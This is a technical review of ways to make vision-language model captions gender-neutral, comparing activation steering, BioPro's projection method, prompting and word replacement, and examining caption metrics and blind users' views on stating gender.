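The neutral content of a caption is everything except the person's gender, such as clothing, objects, actions and place. A simple test of whether it stays the same is to remove the word for the person from both captions and compare what remains. In the dirt bike example, "riding a dirt bike on a beach" remains in both, so the neutral content is unchanged.

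Khayatan and colleagues report no score of this kind for their gender experiment. The available evidence is five of their captions, their measurements of side effects on other tasks, and one study of a different steering method.

### Comparing captions without the gendered word

This test comes from research on rewriting text in a different style. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019), Mir, Felbo and colleagues examined systems that turn negative reviews into positive ones. A score based on overlapping words penalizes such a system for changing "horrible" to "marvelous", even though it is supposed to make that change. The researchers therefore compiled a list of sentiment words and removed or masked them before comparing the texts. Masking also raised human raters' agreement on how much content had survived from 0.173 to 0.297, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That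 is still fairly low, so even human ratings of preservation are very noisy.

Gendered words are easier to list than sentiment words, although the list must include pronouns. A role such as "skier" needs a separate check because it can add information. Age also needs one, because removing both "man" and "child" from the captions would hide a change from an adult to a child.

In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) tested common similarity scores without this step on a set of 500 rewritten sentences they built. Some sentences changed the style a lot but kept the content, while others stayed close to the original wording but contained a deliberate error, such as China's president having lunch with Brazil's first lady instead of its president. Many of the scores showed no correlation with human ratings on this set, because they can't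 distinguish an intended change from a mistake.

The deliberate errors were of three types: a substituted detail, a dropped one and an invented one. All three can occur in steered captions. If D is the set of content words in the original caption after removing words for people, and D′ is the same set for the steered caption, two simple measures are

share kept = |D ∩ D′| / |D| and share not new = |D ∩ D′| / |D′|.

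Dropped details lower the first measure, invented details lower the second, and substitutions lower both. Neither measure accounts for synonyms or shows whether a new detail is true, since checking that requires the photo.

Pauli and colleagues propose a more flexible score that uses a language model. The model computes the probability of each word in the new text under three instructions: to rewrite the original in the new style, to paraphrase it, and to repeat it. The score takes the logarithm of the highest of the three probabilities for each word and averages it over the words. In a gender-neutral rewrite, "person" would be likely under the rewrite instruction and "red jacket" under the repeat instruction, while an invented "trees" would be unlikely under all three. But the score covers only words that are in the new text. If "in a red jacket" is dropped, the main sign is one unexpected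 word where the phrase should have started, so the direct comparison is better suited to finding dropped details.

### The five published captions

The main paper gives two captions before and after steering, without stating which method produced them. The supplement gives three more photos, each with an original caption, one from coarse steering and one from fine-grained steering. The figure's legend lists the captions in that order. The note about the boy in pajamas is consistent with this order, because it describes fine-grained steering as successful and coarse steering as unsuccessful, and only the third caption lacks the word "boy".

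The table compares the content words, leaving out the words for people and small words such as "with" and "next".

| Original caption | Steering | Words kept | Lost | Added |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Boy with curly hair | Not stated | 5 of 6 | young | – |
| Man on a dirt bike | Not stated | 4 of 4 | – | – |
| Man in a red jacket | Coarse | 5 of 5 | – | – |
| Man in a red jacket | Fine-grained | 3 of 5 | red, jacket | trees, background |
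| Boy in pajamas | Coarse | 5 of 5 | – | – |
| Boy in pajamas | Fine-grained | 3 of 5 | pajamas, television | Nintendo, Wii |
| Woman in a white and blue shirt | Coarse | 4 of 8 | wearing, white, blue, shirt | – |
| Woman in a white and blue shirt | Fine-grained | 4 of 8 | wearing, white, blue, shirt | tennis player |

**The boy with curly hair.** "Young" disappears, but the new word, "child", conveys the same thing, and the hair and the video game remain.

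**The man on the dirt bike.** Only "man" changes.

For the photo of a man in a red jacket, both methods replace "man" with "skier" and keep the description of skiing down a snowy hill. Coarse steering also keeps the jacket, while fine-grained steering drops it and mentions trees in the background instead, without making the caption any more neutral.

Coarse steering leaves the caption about a boy in pajamas unchanged, so it fails to remove "boy". Fine-grained steering changes "boy" to "child", but it also drops the pajamas and replaces the television with a Nintendo Wii. The Wii may well be in the photo, in which case one true detail has replaced another.

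In the caption about the woman in the white and blue shirt, both methods drop the shirt and the detail that the tennis racket is next to her. Coarse steering keeps the word "woman", while fine-grained steering changes it to "tennis player". The caption shrinks from 20 words to 11.

In all three photos from the supplement, fine-grained steering removes both the gendered word and the clothing. This may be because the new word leads to a different sentence, since the model writes each word based on the ones before it. But coarse steering also wrote "skier" and kept the jacket, so that word alone doesn't make the model drop the jacket. In the tennis photo, coarse steering removed the shirt without changing "woman", so the vector must have affected the description directly.

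This could happen if the neutral captions mention clothing less often than the gendered ones. That is plausible if, as suggested earlier, they more often describe distant figures, because such captions may describe the setting more than the person's clothes. The difference between the two sets would then include a shift away from clothing, and moving a hidden state all the way to a neutral concept could remove the jacket. The trees in the background fit this explanation, but the Nintendo Wii doesn't fit it particularly well. Counting clothing words in the two sets of training captions would be an easy way to test it.

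The five examples show that neutral content can disappear, but they don't show how often this happens. Khayatan and colleagues chose these captions to illustrate changes in gendered words, and the captions may be unusual in other ways. But they didn't choose them to show missing clothes, so three losses in three photos are a good reason to measure how often neutral content is lost.

### Stronger steering and repeated words

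The best evidence on caption quality comes from the caption-style experiments, where CIDEr scores fell sharply above α = 1 and some outputs only repeated a word or two. Khayatan and colleagues attribute most of the drop to poor captions, though some decline is expected because a caption that mentions more colours will differ more from the human-written ones.

The steering formula suggests why. At the last layer, apart from the rescaling, the vector adds the same amount, α w(t)·s, to the score of token t at every step and for every photo. As α grows, this amount outweighs the part of the score that depends on the photo and the caption so far, and the model picks the token with the largest w(t)·s every time. Suppose "a" leads "red" by 5 points at some step, and the vector raises "red" by 4 points relative to "a" for each unit of α. The model still writes "a" at α = 1, but at α = 2 it writes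 "red", and it may do so again at the next step. The effect is less direct at layer 20, where the researchers steered captions, but the repeated words suggest that the later layers can't make up for a large α.

In question answering, stronger steering was also less selective. As α increased to 2, LLaVA gave the target answer more often even when the original answer was not among the human answers. Steering towards a whole type of answer, such as numbers, with a large α produced the same few answers again and again.

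The gender experiment used α = 1, which is about where captions began to deteriorate in the style experiments. This suggests that the gender captions would still be fluent, and the published ones are. It is much weaker evidence that they keep their other details, because a caption can leave out a jacket and still read well. For example, steering towards places at α = 1 in the style experiments made the captions mention colours less often.

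Vectors between pairs of concepts can also change words other than the intended one. Khayatan and colleagues show which words became more common in captions under several of these vectors, but not which became rarer. One vector added 109 uses of "black", but also 33 of "white", 26 of "shirt" and 22 of "man".

### Side effects on answers

The table extends the earlier question-answering results to three changes in each of the three models. It shows accuracy on the question type each vector targets (yes/no, number or other) and the largest drop in accuracy on any other type.

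| Model | Change | Targeted type before (%) | After (%) | Largest drop elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes to no | 90.8 | 69.0 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1 to 3 | 58.5 | 54.5 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | White to black | 71.1 | 58.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | Yes to no | 95.2 | 65.0 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 1 to 3 | 77.3 | 41.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | White to black | 74.7 | 68.3 | 0.9 |
| Idefics2 | Yes to no | 93.8 | 65.0 | 11.5 |
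| Idefics2 | 1 to 3 | 62.6 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| Idefics2 | White to black | 73.8 | 64.3 | 0.0 |

In seven of the nine rows, accuracy barely changed on questions of another type. The damage was mostly limited to questions where the new answer was at least plausible, but there it could be severe. In Qwen2-VL, the vector from "1" to "3" removed 187 answers of "1" and added 291 of "3", so at least 104 of the new answers replaced an answer other than "1".

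If captions behave the same way, a vector towards "person" should mainly affect positions where a word for a person would fit, and leave "beach" alone. The lost jackets and pajamas don't follow this pattern. Steering can damage more text in a caption than in a short answer, because a caption has a dozen later words that depend on the earlier ones. LLaVA's answers also come from steering at the last layer, where a vector is less able to change how the model describes a scene. These results are therefore a fairly optimistic guide to captions. They also come from single vectors, so they can't show whether steering with pairs of concepts preserves more or less of the text.

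### A steering method tested on one kept detail

Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time*, checked whether the models still mentioned a specific neutral detail, the person's occupation. Their main method also starts from a difference between two averages, but it removes that direction from the hidden states at every layer instead of adding a vector at one layer. They asked the models open-ended questions about photos labeled by occupation and counted how often the answers named that occupation.

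With gender steering, LLaVA-1.5 named the correct occupation 17% less often on a set of synthetic images and 4.5% less often on real photos. Llama-3.2 named it 15% less often on the synthetic images but 39% more often on the photos. With a second method, which computes the steering direction from the input image alone, LLaVA named the correct occupation 6% less often on the synthetic images and just as often on the photos, but this method also removed fewer mentions of gender. The side effects therefore depend on the model, the images and the method.

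The same study shows how an overall score can miss such a loss. When the researchers steered LLaVA away from mentioning race, it named the occupation 30% less often on the synthetic images. Yet GPT-4o judged that 70.5% of the answers matched those images without steering and 71.8% with it. This makes sense because an answer that leaves out "doctor" can still describe a doctor accurately. A judge that looks only for false statements would also accept a caption that leaves out a skier's jacket.

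### What caption scores measure

Three automatic scores are common in captioning research, and each compares the caption with something different.

- **CIDEr** compares the caption with several human captions of the same photo. It counts shared words and short phrases, and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset.
- **METEOR** matches individual words with those in a human caption, allowing for different word forms and synonyms. It combines the share of the caption's words that match with the share of the human caption's words that are covered, and deducts points when the matching words are in a different order.
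- **CLIPScore** needs no human captions. CLIP, the network that LLaVA uses as its image encoder, turns the photo and the caption into one vector each, and the score is based on their cosine similarity.

CIDEr and METEOR can penalize a steered caption for omitting a red jacket only if a human caption mentions the jacket. The workers who wrote the COCO captions were told to leave out unimportant details, so many of them probably ignored clothing. If no human caption mentions the jacket, omitting it could even raise the score, because the remaining words match better. Both scores also tend to penalize the intended change from "man" to "person" when the human captions contain "man".

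Comparing the steered caption with the unsteered one solves the first problem but not the second. The original caption of the skier has 12 words. Changing "man" to "person" leaves 11 unchanged, and so does changing "red" to "blue". A plain count of shared words therefore scores both captions the same, although the first change is intended and the second is an error. Masking the words for people before counting would distinguish them.

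CLIPScore has a different weakness because it reduces the whole caption to a single vector. One missing detail may have little effect on the score, and a new detail, such as the trees, can offset the loss. Small changes are therefore hard to interpret. For example, the method of Lin and colleagues barely changed LLaVA-1.5's METEOR score (0.317 to 0.315) or its CLIPScore (0.316 to 0.315). These results rule out widespread damage, but not the loss of a detail in some captions.

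CLIPScore is also biased by gender. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) collected 92,049 images of people with various professions, activities and objects. For each image, they wrote one caption with the correct gender and one with the wrong gender, and checked which scored higher. For 55% of the professions, activities and objects, CLIPScore's accuracy differed significantly between images of women and men. It was more accurate for women with necklaces and makeup artists, and for men with miners and basketball.

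CIDEr, METEOR and three similar scores showed no such bias, but the test almost guarantees this result. The human-style reference always contained the correct gender and otherwise nearly the same words as the captions, so the correct caption always shared more words with it. With the reference "a photo of a woman who is a doctor", CIDEr gave 0.61 to the caption with "woman" and 0.33 to the one with "man". A caption scores higher when its gender matches the reference, even if the writer of the reference guessed the gender. Counting shared words would also treat "person" exactly like the wrong gender, since neither word is in the reference.

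Qiu and colleagues then corrected the wrong gender words in a captioning model's output on COCO. CIDEr rose from 132.2 to 147.0, but CLIPScore barely changed, from 76.3 to 76.2. If correcting the word for the main person in the photo doesn't visibly change the average, omitting a shirt from the caption is unlikely to change it either. When they trained the model to maximize CLIPScore, gender errors on their own images rose from 6.3% to 6.8%. Choosing a steering strength by CLIPScore would carry a similar risk.

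Adding CIDEr to CLIPScore removed the measured bias, and the combined score agreed better with human ratings than either score alone. But for steered captions, the combined score still depends on human-written captions that may specify a gender and omit the jacket.

Human raters could measure the losses directly. They would see the photo and two captions with the words for people masked, without knowing which caption was steered, and mark each detail as kept, dropped, substituted or invented. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how many details change from the disturbance alone. Even 200 captions per method would be enough to tell occasional losses from routine ones. If 30% of them had lost a detail, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points.

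## Neutral words for everyone or only where gender cannot be seen

Even a method that changed only the gendered word would need a rule for when to change it. Counting every conversion to a neutral word as a success assumes that "person" is always better than "man" or "woman". Many people who write, study or rely on image descriptions disagree, and the same steered caption can be a success under one aim and an error under another.

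### Three aims for gendered words

The simplest aim is never to state gender. Facebook chose this for the descriptions it generates automatically for blind users, as Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021) report in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*. The company left out words such as "woman" and "boy" because it considered gender too complex and personal to judge from a photo. In 2020, Google replaced "man" and "woman" with "person" in its image-labelling service, on the grounds that appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender. In 2021, however, Amazon's service still predicted male or female from faces, and Microsoft's captions appeared to mention gender in only some cases.

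The best argument for using neutral words for everyone is that gender mistakes are hard to catch and can hurt. A blind reader can't compare the caption with the photo, and the person in the photo may never see the caption. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) reports that being misgendered by a machine can feel worse than by a person, because software seems objective and gives people no way to correct it. Even a correct guess may do some harm. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) lists five kinds of harm, including imposing an identity category on people without their consent.

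Museums tend to aim for a middle position, stating gender only when the image shows it. The Cooper Hewitt museum in New York and the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago both use "person" by default. Cooper Hewitt makes an exception where gender is "clearly performed and/or verifiable", while the Chicago museum requires it to be both evident and verifiable. They argue that equal access means telling blind visitors what sighted visitors can see. Lin and colleagues apply the same aim to captioning models. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) argues that using a neutral word when a person's gender is unclear is as important as using the right gendered word when it is clear.

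A third aim is to state gender equally accurately for all groups. Xiang and colleagues measure this by subtracting the error rate for women from the error rate for men. They count a caption of one person as wrong if it mentions the other gender or both genders. This aim addresses the harm that researchers first found in captioning models, when Burns and colleagues' baseline misgendered women far more often than men. It also doesn't require deciding how clearly a photo must show someone's gender before a caption may state it.

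The error gap is zero for a model that is wrong about half of the men and half of the women, and also for a model that never states gender. Xiang and colleagues therefore also report the reveal rate, the share of captions that state gender. This rate should also be compared between groups. If a model states the gender of 90% of men and 60% of women and never makes a mistake, the error gap is zero, but readers of the captions will come across far fewer women than the photos contain. Among the harms that Wang and colleagues list, this is closest to erasing, which means failing to recognise people or attributes associated with a social group.

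### Three difficult cases

If a photo shows a skateboarder from behind and nothing else indicates gender, "person" is the right word whether the aim is to state only visible gender or none at all. Aiming for equal accuracy between men and women does not determine which word to use for a single photo. If a model calls every such skateboarder "man", it will be wrong only about the women, and an accuracy gap will appear over many photos. Choosing "man" or "woman" at random would close the gap but still misgender half of the skateboarders.

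People whose appearance misleads are harder to describe correctly. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports interviews with visually impaired users of Be My AI, an app that describes photos. One user said the app got someone's gender wrong because it mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair. For another user's photo of a woman with short hair, the app "just said a person". The researchers describe both as limitations of the app, but the neutral word avoided a mistake.

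A rule based on visible gender fails when the describer is confident but wrong. Comparing labels from several describers can reveal some of these errors. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had three workers label the perceived gender of each of 28,315 people in COCO photos. The labels conflicted most often for children, people with obscured faces and people who didn't fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. But the rule would still treat a person's gender as clear if all three workers made the same wrong assumption.

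Equal accuracy doesn't solve this either, because it is usually measured across only two groups, and "man" and "woman" may both be wrong for a non-binary person. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) cites findings that gender recognition systems perform worse on transgender and gender non-conforming people and can't recognise non-binary people at all. Language models may also fall back on binary words when they lack information about someone's gender, according to *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021).

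The most relevant evidence comes from people who use image descriptions and can also be misdescribed by them. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users who were also Black, Indigenous, people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said that being misrepresented had affected them particularly badly. One participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried a Microsoft app that described them sometimes as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. Participants accepted descriptions based on the gender listed on someone's social media profile, but a captioning model given only the photo doesn't have that information.

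The same people often wanted to know what others looked like. Nineteen of the 25 found this extremely important when identity was the topic of a conversation, and some wanted to know who was represented in films and advertising. Captions that never state gender would withhold information that sighted people get at a glance. But several participants didn't want gender stated in every description, because reading the word "woman" can draw more attention to gender than seeing the photo would.

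When the describer can't confirm someone's identity, 24 of the 25 participants preferred concrete visual details to identity labels, which suggests a partial solution. For gender, this means describing clothing, accessories and hairstyle, as in "a person with a beard and a red jacket", so that readers can draw their own conclusions. Two participants worried that such wording withholds information from blind people, and felt that sighted describers who make assumptions about identity should share them. The preference for visual details makes the loss of clothing descriptions in Khayatan and colleagues' steering examples a more serious problem, because a caption that loses both "man" and "red jacket" gives the reader neither the label nor any evidence for it.

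Captions could also leave gender out and let users ask for it, since apps such as Be My AI accept follow-up questions. The answer could express doubt, although Facebook's experience suggests that this is hard to do well. When it tested showing a confidence level with each label, users found it "cumbersome and hard to interpret". Bennett and colleagues' participants were divided on whether AI should describe race, gender and disability at all. Six wanted such features released, nine wanted to wait for improvements, and ten doubted that AI was suitable for the task.

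Stating gender only when it is visible seems the best default for the skateboarder and for the blind reader, but never stating it is safer when appearance misleads. Equal accuracy is more useful as a check on either policy than as a rule for writing captions.

### What models do when gender is hidden

Follow-up questions are useful only if the model can detect when a photo doesn't show the answer. In Marin-Llobet and colleagues' study of ambiguous images, the models mostly used neutral words in free descriptions but answered "male" when they had to choose. Asking for an explanation didn't prevent this. Shown a figure in a flower shop, Qwen2-VL wrote that such shops are typically associated with women, added that the job is not gender-specific, and answered "male".

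Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined what the models represent internally before they answer. They compared the hidden state of each visual token with a balanced list of male and female words, found the 20 closest words, and subtracted the male share from the female share. A token whose closest words are 15 female and 5 male therefore scores 0.5. An image's score is the average over the 5% of its visual tokens with the strongest associations.

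For images of florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the female association rose until the middle layers and then fell sharply towards the end of the network. In several cases the association became male. For firefighters and construction workers, the male association lasted through all the layers. The researchers found no occupation that had a male association inside the network but mostly female guesses. The base version of Qwen2-VL, before instruction training, showed a milder form of the same pattern, so instruction training doesn't seem to have created it.

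These are correlations, but the researchers also tested the effect of removing a gender direction. They subtracted the average vector for male words from the average for female words, and removed the resulting direction from the visual tokens at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL. Female guesses fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, while guesses for firefighters stayed entirely male. With only 20 images per occupation, the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction of the change is informative. When the model had to choose a gender, the removal mostly took away the evidence for "female" and left the default of "male" instead of making the model neutral.

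This kind of edit causes fewer problems in captions than in answers to questions about gender, because in a caption the model can write "person". Anyone who uses it for neutral captions should switch it off before asking the model about gender, or at least test those answers separately.

### How BioPro selects and edits images

BioPro, short for Bias Orthogonal Projection, tries to make captions neutral only where the image doesn't show gender. Lin and colleagues published it in December 2025, and a version appeared at ACM Multimedia 2026. They set three requirements for an edit that changes the model's representation of an image and prompt from h to h̃.

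- **Neutrality.** For an ambiguous image, the probability of a gendered word in the caption should be close to 0.
- **Faithfulness.** For an explicit image, the probability of the gendered word that fits the image should stay about the same, so the ratio of the new probability to the old one is close to 1.
- **Preservation.** For any image, h̃ should stay close to h, with d(h̃, h) ≤ ε for some measure of distance d and a small tolerance ε.

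The researchers find the gender directions using 5,000 pairs of synthetic images. The images in each pair are similar except that one shows a man and the other a woman. The model processes both, and subtracting the female representation from the male one gives one difference vector per pair. These vectors form the columns of a matrix D = H_m − H_f.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) then factors the matrix as

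D = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the differences they account for. BioPro keeps the first k as its gender subspace. Suppose two pairs give the differences (4, 1, 0) and (4, −1, 0). Their average is (4, 0, 0), which misses the variation in the second number because 1 and −1 cancel out. SVD finds (1, 0, 0) as the main direction and (0, 1, 0) as the next, so k = 2 captures both.

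The edit removes the part of h that lies in this subspace. If U_k contains the first k directions, then

h̃ = h − U_k U_kᵀ h.

Projecting out the two directions above turns both (3, 2, 5) and (−3, 2, 5) into (0, 0, 5). Projection can therefore correct male and female representations in opposite directions, which adding a single steering vector can't do.

Projection assumes that a neutral representation has a value of about zero along each gender direction, because the formula doesn't subtract an average first. Cyberey and colleagues' results in text models showed that this neutral point can shift between datasets. Projection can also change the rest of the caption if the subspace contains anything besides gender. For example, if the men and women in the synthetic pairs also differ in hair or clothing, the edit may remove some of that information. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a linear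 method may not separate gender completely from other content.

The last step decides which images to edit. For each image, BioPro calculates |u₁·h|, the size of the representation's component along the first gender direction. Explicit images tend to have larger values than ambiguous ones. The researchers fit a skewed bell curve to the values of each group in a validation set, p_n for ambiguous images and p_e for explicit ones. They choose the threshold δ that maximises

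∫₀^δ p_n(x) dx + λ ∫_δ^∞ p_e(x) dx.

The first integral is the share of ambiguous images that BioPro edits, and the second is the share of explicit images that it leaves alone. Setting the derivative to zero gives p_n(δ) = λ p_e(δ), so with λ = 1 the threshold is where the two curves cross. BioPro edits only the images below the threshold.

According to this formula, a larger λ should protect more explicit images from editing, but in the published results it led to more editing. With k = 2, raising λ from 2 to 4 reduced the share of gendered captions from 70.3% to 67.3% on explicit images and from 25.2% to 21.5% on ambiguous ones. The same happened with k = 1 and k = 4. The code may apply λ differently from the printed formula, which anyone reproducing the method should check.

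A more basic problem is that a strong gender signal doesn't always mean that gender is visible. Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed only the colour of the clothing in ambiguous images. Pink scrubs more than doubled the female association for nurses compared with blue ones, and a pink hat roughly halved the male association for construction workers. If BioPro's first direction responds similarly to colour, BioPro could leave the caption for a nurse in pink scrubs unedited because the colour is a stereotyped cue.

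The threshold could also treat men and women differently. It ignores the sign of the component, which is fair only if the two groups lie about equally far from zero. Suppose the component is typically +4 for men and −2 for women, and the threshold is 3. BioPro would then leave most men as "man" and change many women to "person". Lin and colleagues don't report separate results for men and women, so their figures don't show whether this happens.

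### BioPro's results

The evaluation uses the labels that Zhao and colleagues collected for COCO. Annotators could mark a person as "unsure", and the label for each image generally comes from the largest person in it. These labels gave 3,410 ambiguous images and 10,780 explicit ones. Lin and colleagues used half for validation and half for testing.

They measured the share of captions that contain a gendered word. On ambiguous images, this rate, B_n, should be low. On explicit images, the rate B_e should stay close to the unedited model's rate, B_e⁰. A composite score combines the two:

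C = √(B_n² + (B_e − B_e⁰)²).

Lower scores are better. The comparison includes two prompts that tell the model not to state gender when it is unclear. It also includes LIBRA, which corrects finished captions, and SFID, which changes the model's representations. All figures except the composite scores are percentages.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, ambiguous | LLaVA-1.5, explicit | Composite | LLaVA-NeXT, ambiguous | LLaVA-NeXT, explicit | Composite |
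|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 36.2 | 80.3 | 36.2 | 15.9 | 72.6 | 15.9 |
| Prompt 1 | 21.8 | 61.8 | 28.6 | 8.3 | 48.9 | 25.1 |
| Prompt 2 | 16.3 | 54.9 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 38.7 | 34.6 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 93.4 | 72.1 |
| SFID | 35.5 | 79.7 | 35.5 | 16.3 | 73.4 | 16.4 |
| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 25.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 | 14.9 |
| BioPro without selection | 20.3 | 61.9 | 27.4 | 11.3 | 55.5 | 20.5 |

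BioPro has the best composite score on both models, and the threshold clearly contributes to this. Without it, BioPro edits every image. In LLaVA-NeXT, adding the threshold preserved gendered words for another 8.5% of explicit images and left them in only 0.9% more of the ambiguous captions. In LLaVA-1.5, the increases were 6.8% and 2.7%.

The edit is still much less selective than intended. In LLaVA-1.5, the rate of gendered captions fell by 13.2 points on ambiguous images and 11.5 on explicit ones. In LLaVA-NeXT, it fell by 3.6 points on ambiguous images and 8.5 on explicit ones, so the images that should have stayed the same changed more. In relative terms, the drop was larger for ambiguous images, at 23% compared with 12%. But the composite score improved by less than one point, from 15.9 to 14.9.

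The composite score also does not account for how common each type of image is. COCO has about three times as many explicit images as ambiguous ones, and the test set contains half of the images of each type. On this set, BioPro made a net total of about 60 captions of ambiguous images neutral in LLaVA-NeXT and removed the gendered words from about 460 captions of explicit images. In LLaVA-1.5, the totals were about 225 and 620. Anyone who wants captions to include visible gender might reasonably prefer the unedited LLaVA-NeXT.

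Someone who never wants captions to state gender would rank the methods differently. The second prompt gave the lowest rates of gendered words on both types of image in both models. LIBRA was the worst choice for that purpose because it made gendered words much more common, even on ambiguous images.

BioPro's caption scores were almost the same as those of the unedited models. In LLaVA-NeXT, METEOR went from 0.237 to 0.238 and CLIPScore from 0.330 to 0.329, and the changes in LLaVA-1.5 were similarly small. LIBRA had the highest METEOR scores, at 0.339 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.263 for LLaVA-NeXT, probably because the human captions often contain gendered words too. LIBRA's CLIPScores were the lowest, at 0.309 and 0.314.

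### When one score's success is another's error

The same edit can count as a success or a failure depending on whether it is scored with Khayatan and colleagues' conversion count or BioPro's rates. The table uses two of Lin and colleagues' photos, one of a skateboarder whose gender is unclear and one of a woman in a coat and scarf. The last two edits are hypothetical.

| Photo | Edit | Conversion count | BioPro's rates |
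|---|---|---|---|
| Skateboarder | "young man" to "person" | Success | Success |
| Woman in a coat | None | Failure | Success |
| Woman in a coat | "woman" to "person" | Success | Error |
| Woman in a coat | "woman" to "man" | Failure | Success |

The last row shows a gap in BioPro's evaluation. Its second condition requires the correct gendered word, but the rate counts any gendered word, so changing "woman" to "man" does not affect the rate. Detecting this mistake requires a measure of accuracy, such as Xiang and colleagues' error rate.

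The disagreement in the third row probably affects most of Khayatan and colleagues' conversions. They built their vectors from photos where both the human caption and the model's caption stated gender, and they may have filtered their test photos the same way. The person's gender is likely to be visible in many of those photos. Lin and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. If unedited LLaVA-1.5 uses gendered words for 36.2% of the 3,410 ambiguous images and 80.3% of the 10,780 explicit ones, about one in eight of its gendered captions describes an ambiguous image.

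If the same proportion applied to the 632 words that fine-grained steering converted in LLaVA, about 80 conversions would be successes by BioPro's standard and about 550 would be errors. The real split could be quite different, because the two studies used different captions and Zhao and colleagues left out people who were small in the photo, whose gender is often harder to see. Even so, a high conversion count is poor evidence that a method corrects guesses, because a method that removed every accurate gendered word would also have a high count.

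A reasonable defence of Khayatan and colleagues' approach is that human captioners guess gender too, as Burns and colleagues found. *Fairness in AI Systems* (2023) gives examples of COCO photos, including one of a surfer, where every captioner wrote "man" although the person's gender couldn't be determined. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* found that such guesses seemed to be male much more often than female, and that captioners often agreed on them. Requiring the model to agree with the human caption doesn't filter out these cases, because the model may have learned the same guess from similar captions.

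How often captioners guess is less clear. Zhao and colleagues had workers label 5,413 images that already had gender labels taken from human captions. The workers' labels matched the caption-based ones for 66.3% of the images and contradicted them for 1.4%. The remaining 32.3% couldn't be reliably assigned one gender, but they include photos of several people as well as unclear figures, so this share overstates how often captioners guess. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020), three people checked a sample of 400 caption-based labels and confirmed 92% of the labels for women and 95% of those for men. Some of the rejected labels were for photos of people whose gender was unclear.

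The defence therefore applies to some of the conversions but probably not most of them. Even if a third of the photos with gendered human captions were ambiguous, two thirds of the conversions would still remove a gender that people could see, assuming that steering worked equally well on ambiguous and clear photos. That result would suit someone who never wants captions to state gender, but not someone who wants them to state visible gender.

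The simplest remedy is to report conversions separately for ambiguous and explicit images, and to split the explicit ones into men and women. Zhao and colleagues' labels make this possible for many COCO images without new annotation. Also reporting the rate of wrong gendered words would let readers judge the captions whether they want neutral words for everyone or only where gender cannot be seen.

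## Steering compared with prompting, rewriting, retraining and other edits

A short program can also make captions gender-neutral by replacing words after the model has written them, for example changing "man" to "person" in "A man riding a dirt bike on a beach". It converts every word on its list, keeps details such as a jacket, and doesn't need access to the model's hidden states. Steering is worth using for this task only if it offers something that word replacement can't.

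### Replacing words in the finished caption

Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, used a replacement table covering 28 words to remove gendered language from COCO captions. They needed the neutral captions to test whether image search favours photos of men.

| Gendered words | Replacement |
|---|---|
| man, woman, male, female, gentleman, lady | person |
| men, women | people |
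| boy, girl, son, daughter | child |
| boys, girls | children |
| father, mother | parent |
| husband, wife, boyfriend, girlfriend | partner |
| brother, sister | sibling |
| he, she | they |
| his, hers | their |
| him, her | them |

This table contains all eight words on Khayatan and colleagues' gendered list, so replacement would have converted all 794 gendered terms in LLaVA's captions, compared with 632 for fine-grained steering. It would also have converted every term in the other two models' captions, where steering left most of them gendered. Replacement would have kept the red jacket, the pajamas, and the white and blue shirt. Neither Khayatan and colleagues nor Ratzlaff and colleagues report a comparison with word replacement, although making one would take very little work.

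Khayatan and colleagues prefer "skier" to always substituting "person" because it fits the context, but their caption already mentions skiing, so "a person" is just as informative. Context matters more when a caption mentions two people. The replacement table turns "a man and a woman" into "a person and a person", where most people would write "two people". It also treats adjectives as nouns, so "a male skier" becomes "a person skier". A few extra rules would fix the most common cases. Steering might avoid these errors because the model writes the rest of the sentence after the neutral word, but the published conversion counts don't show whether it does.

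Ratzlaff and colleagues raise a related objection, that a list of banned words works poorly for words with several meanings. This is a serious problem for race, because banning "black" and "white" would also keep captions from describing a shirt as black or white. It matters much less for gender, since "man" and "woman" nearly always refer to people.

Pronouns cause more trouble. "Her" should become "their" in "her teeth" but "them" in "next to her", and the table gives only "them". Applied literally, the table would turn "The woman brushes her teeth" into "The person brushes them teeth". Smith and colleagues' example has the correct "their", so their program probably has an extra rule. Verbs must change too, since "he is" should become "they are". Software that identifies parts of speech could correct most of these faults in a plain word list. Steering doesn't guarantee neutral pronouns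 either, as the tennis player's "his hand" in *Learning to Steer* showed.

Word replacement is much harder in languages with grammatical gender. In French, replacing "un homme assis" (a seated man) with "une personne assise" (a seated person) changes the article, noun and participle, and the new phrase is grammatically feminine whoever is in the photo. A word list can't make these changes without a full grammar. The steering results come from English, so they don't show that steering would do better in such languages. A language model could also rewrite the finished caption.

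A fixed list also misses words such as "guy", "fireman" and "grandmother", though they are easy to add once someone notices. Steering has an advantage in principle, because a vector that lowers the score of "man" may also lower the score of "guy", but Khayatan and colleagues' conversion counts can't show whether it does.

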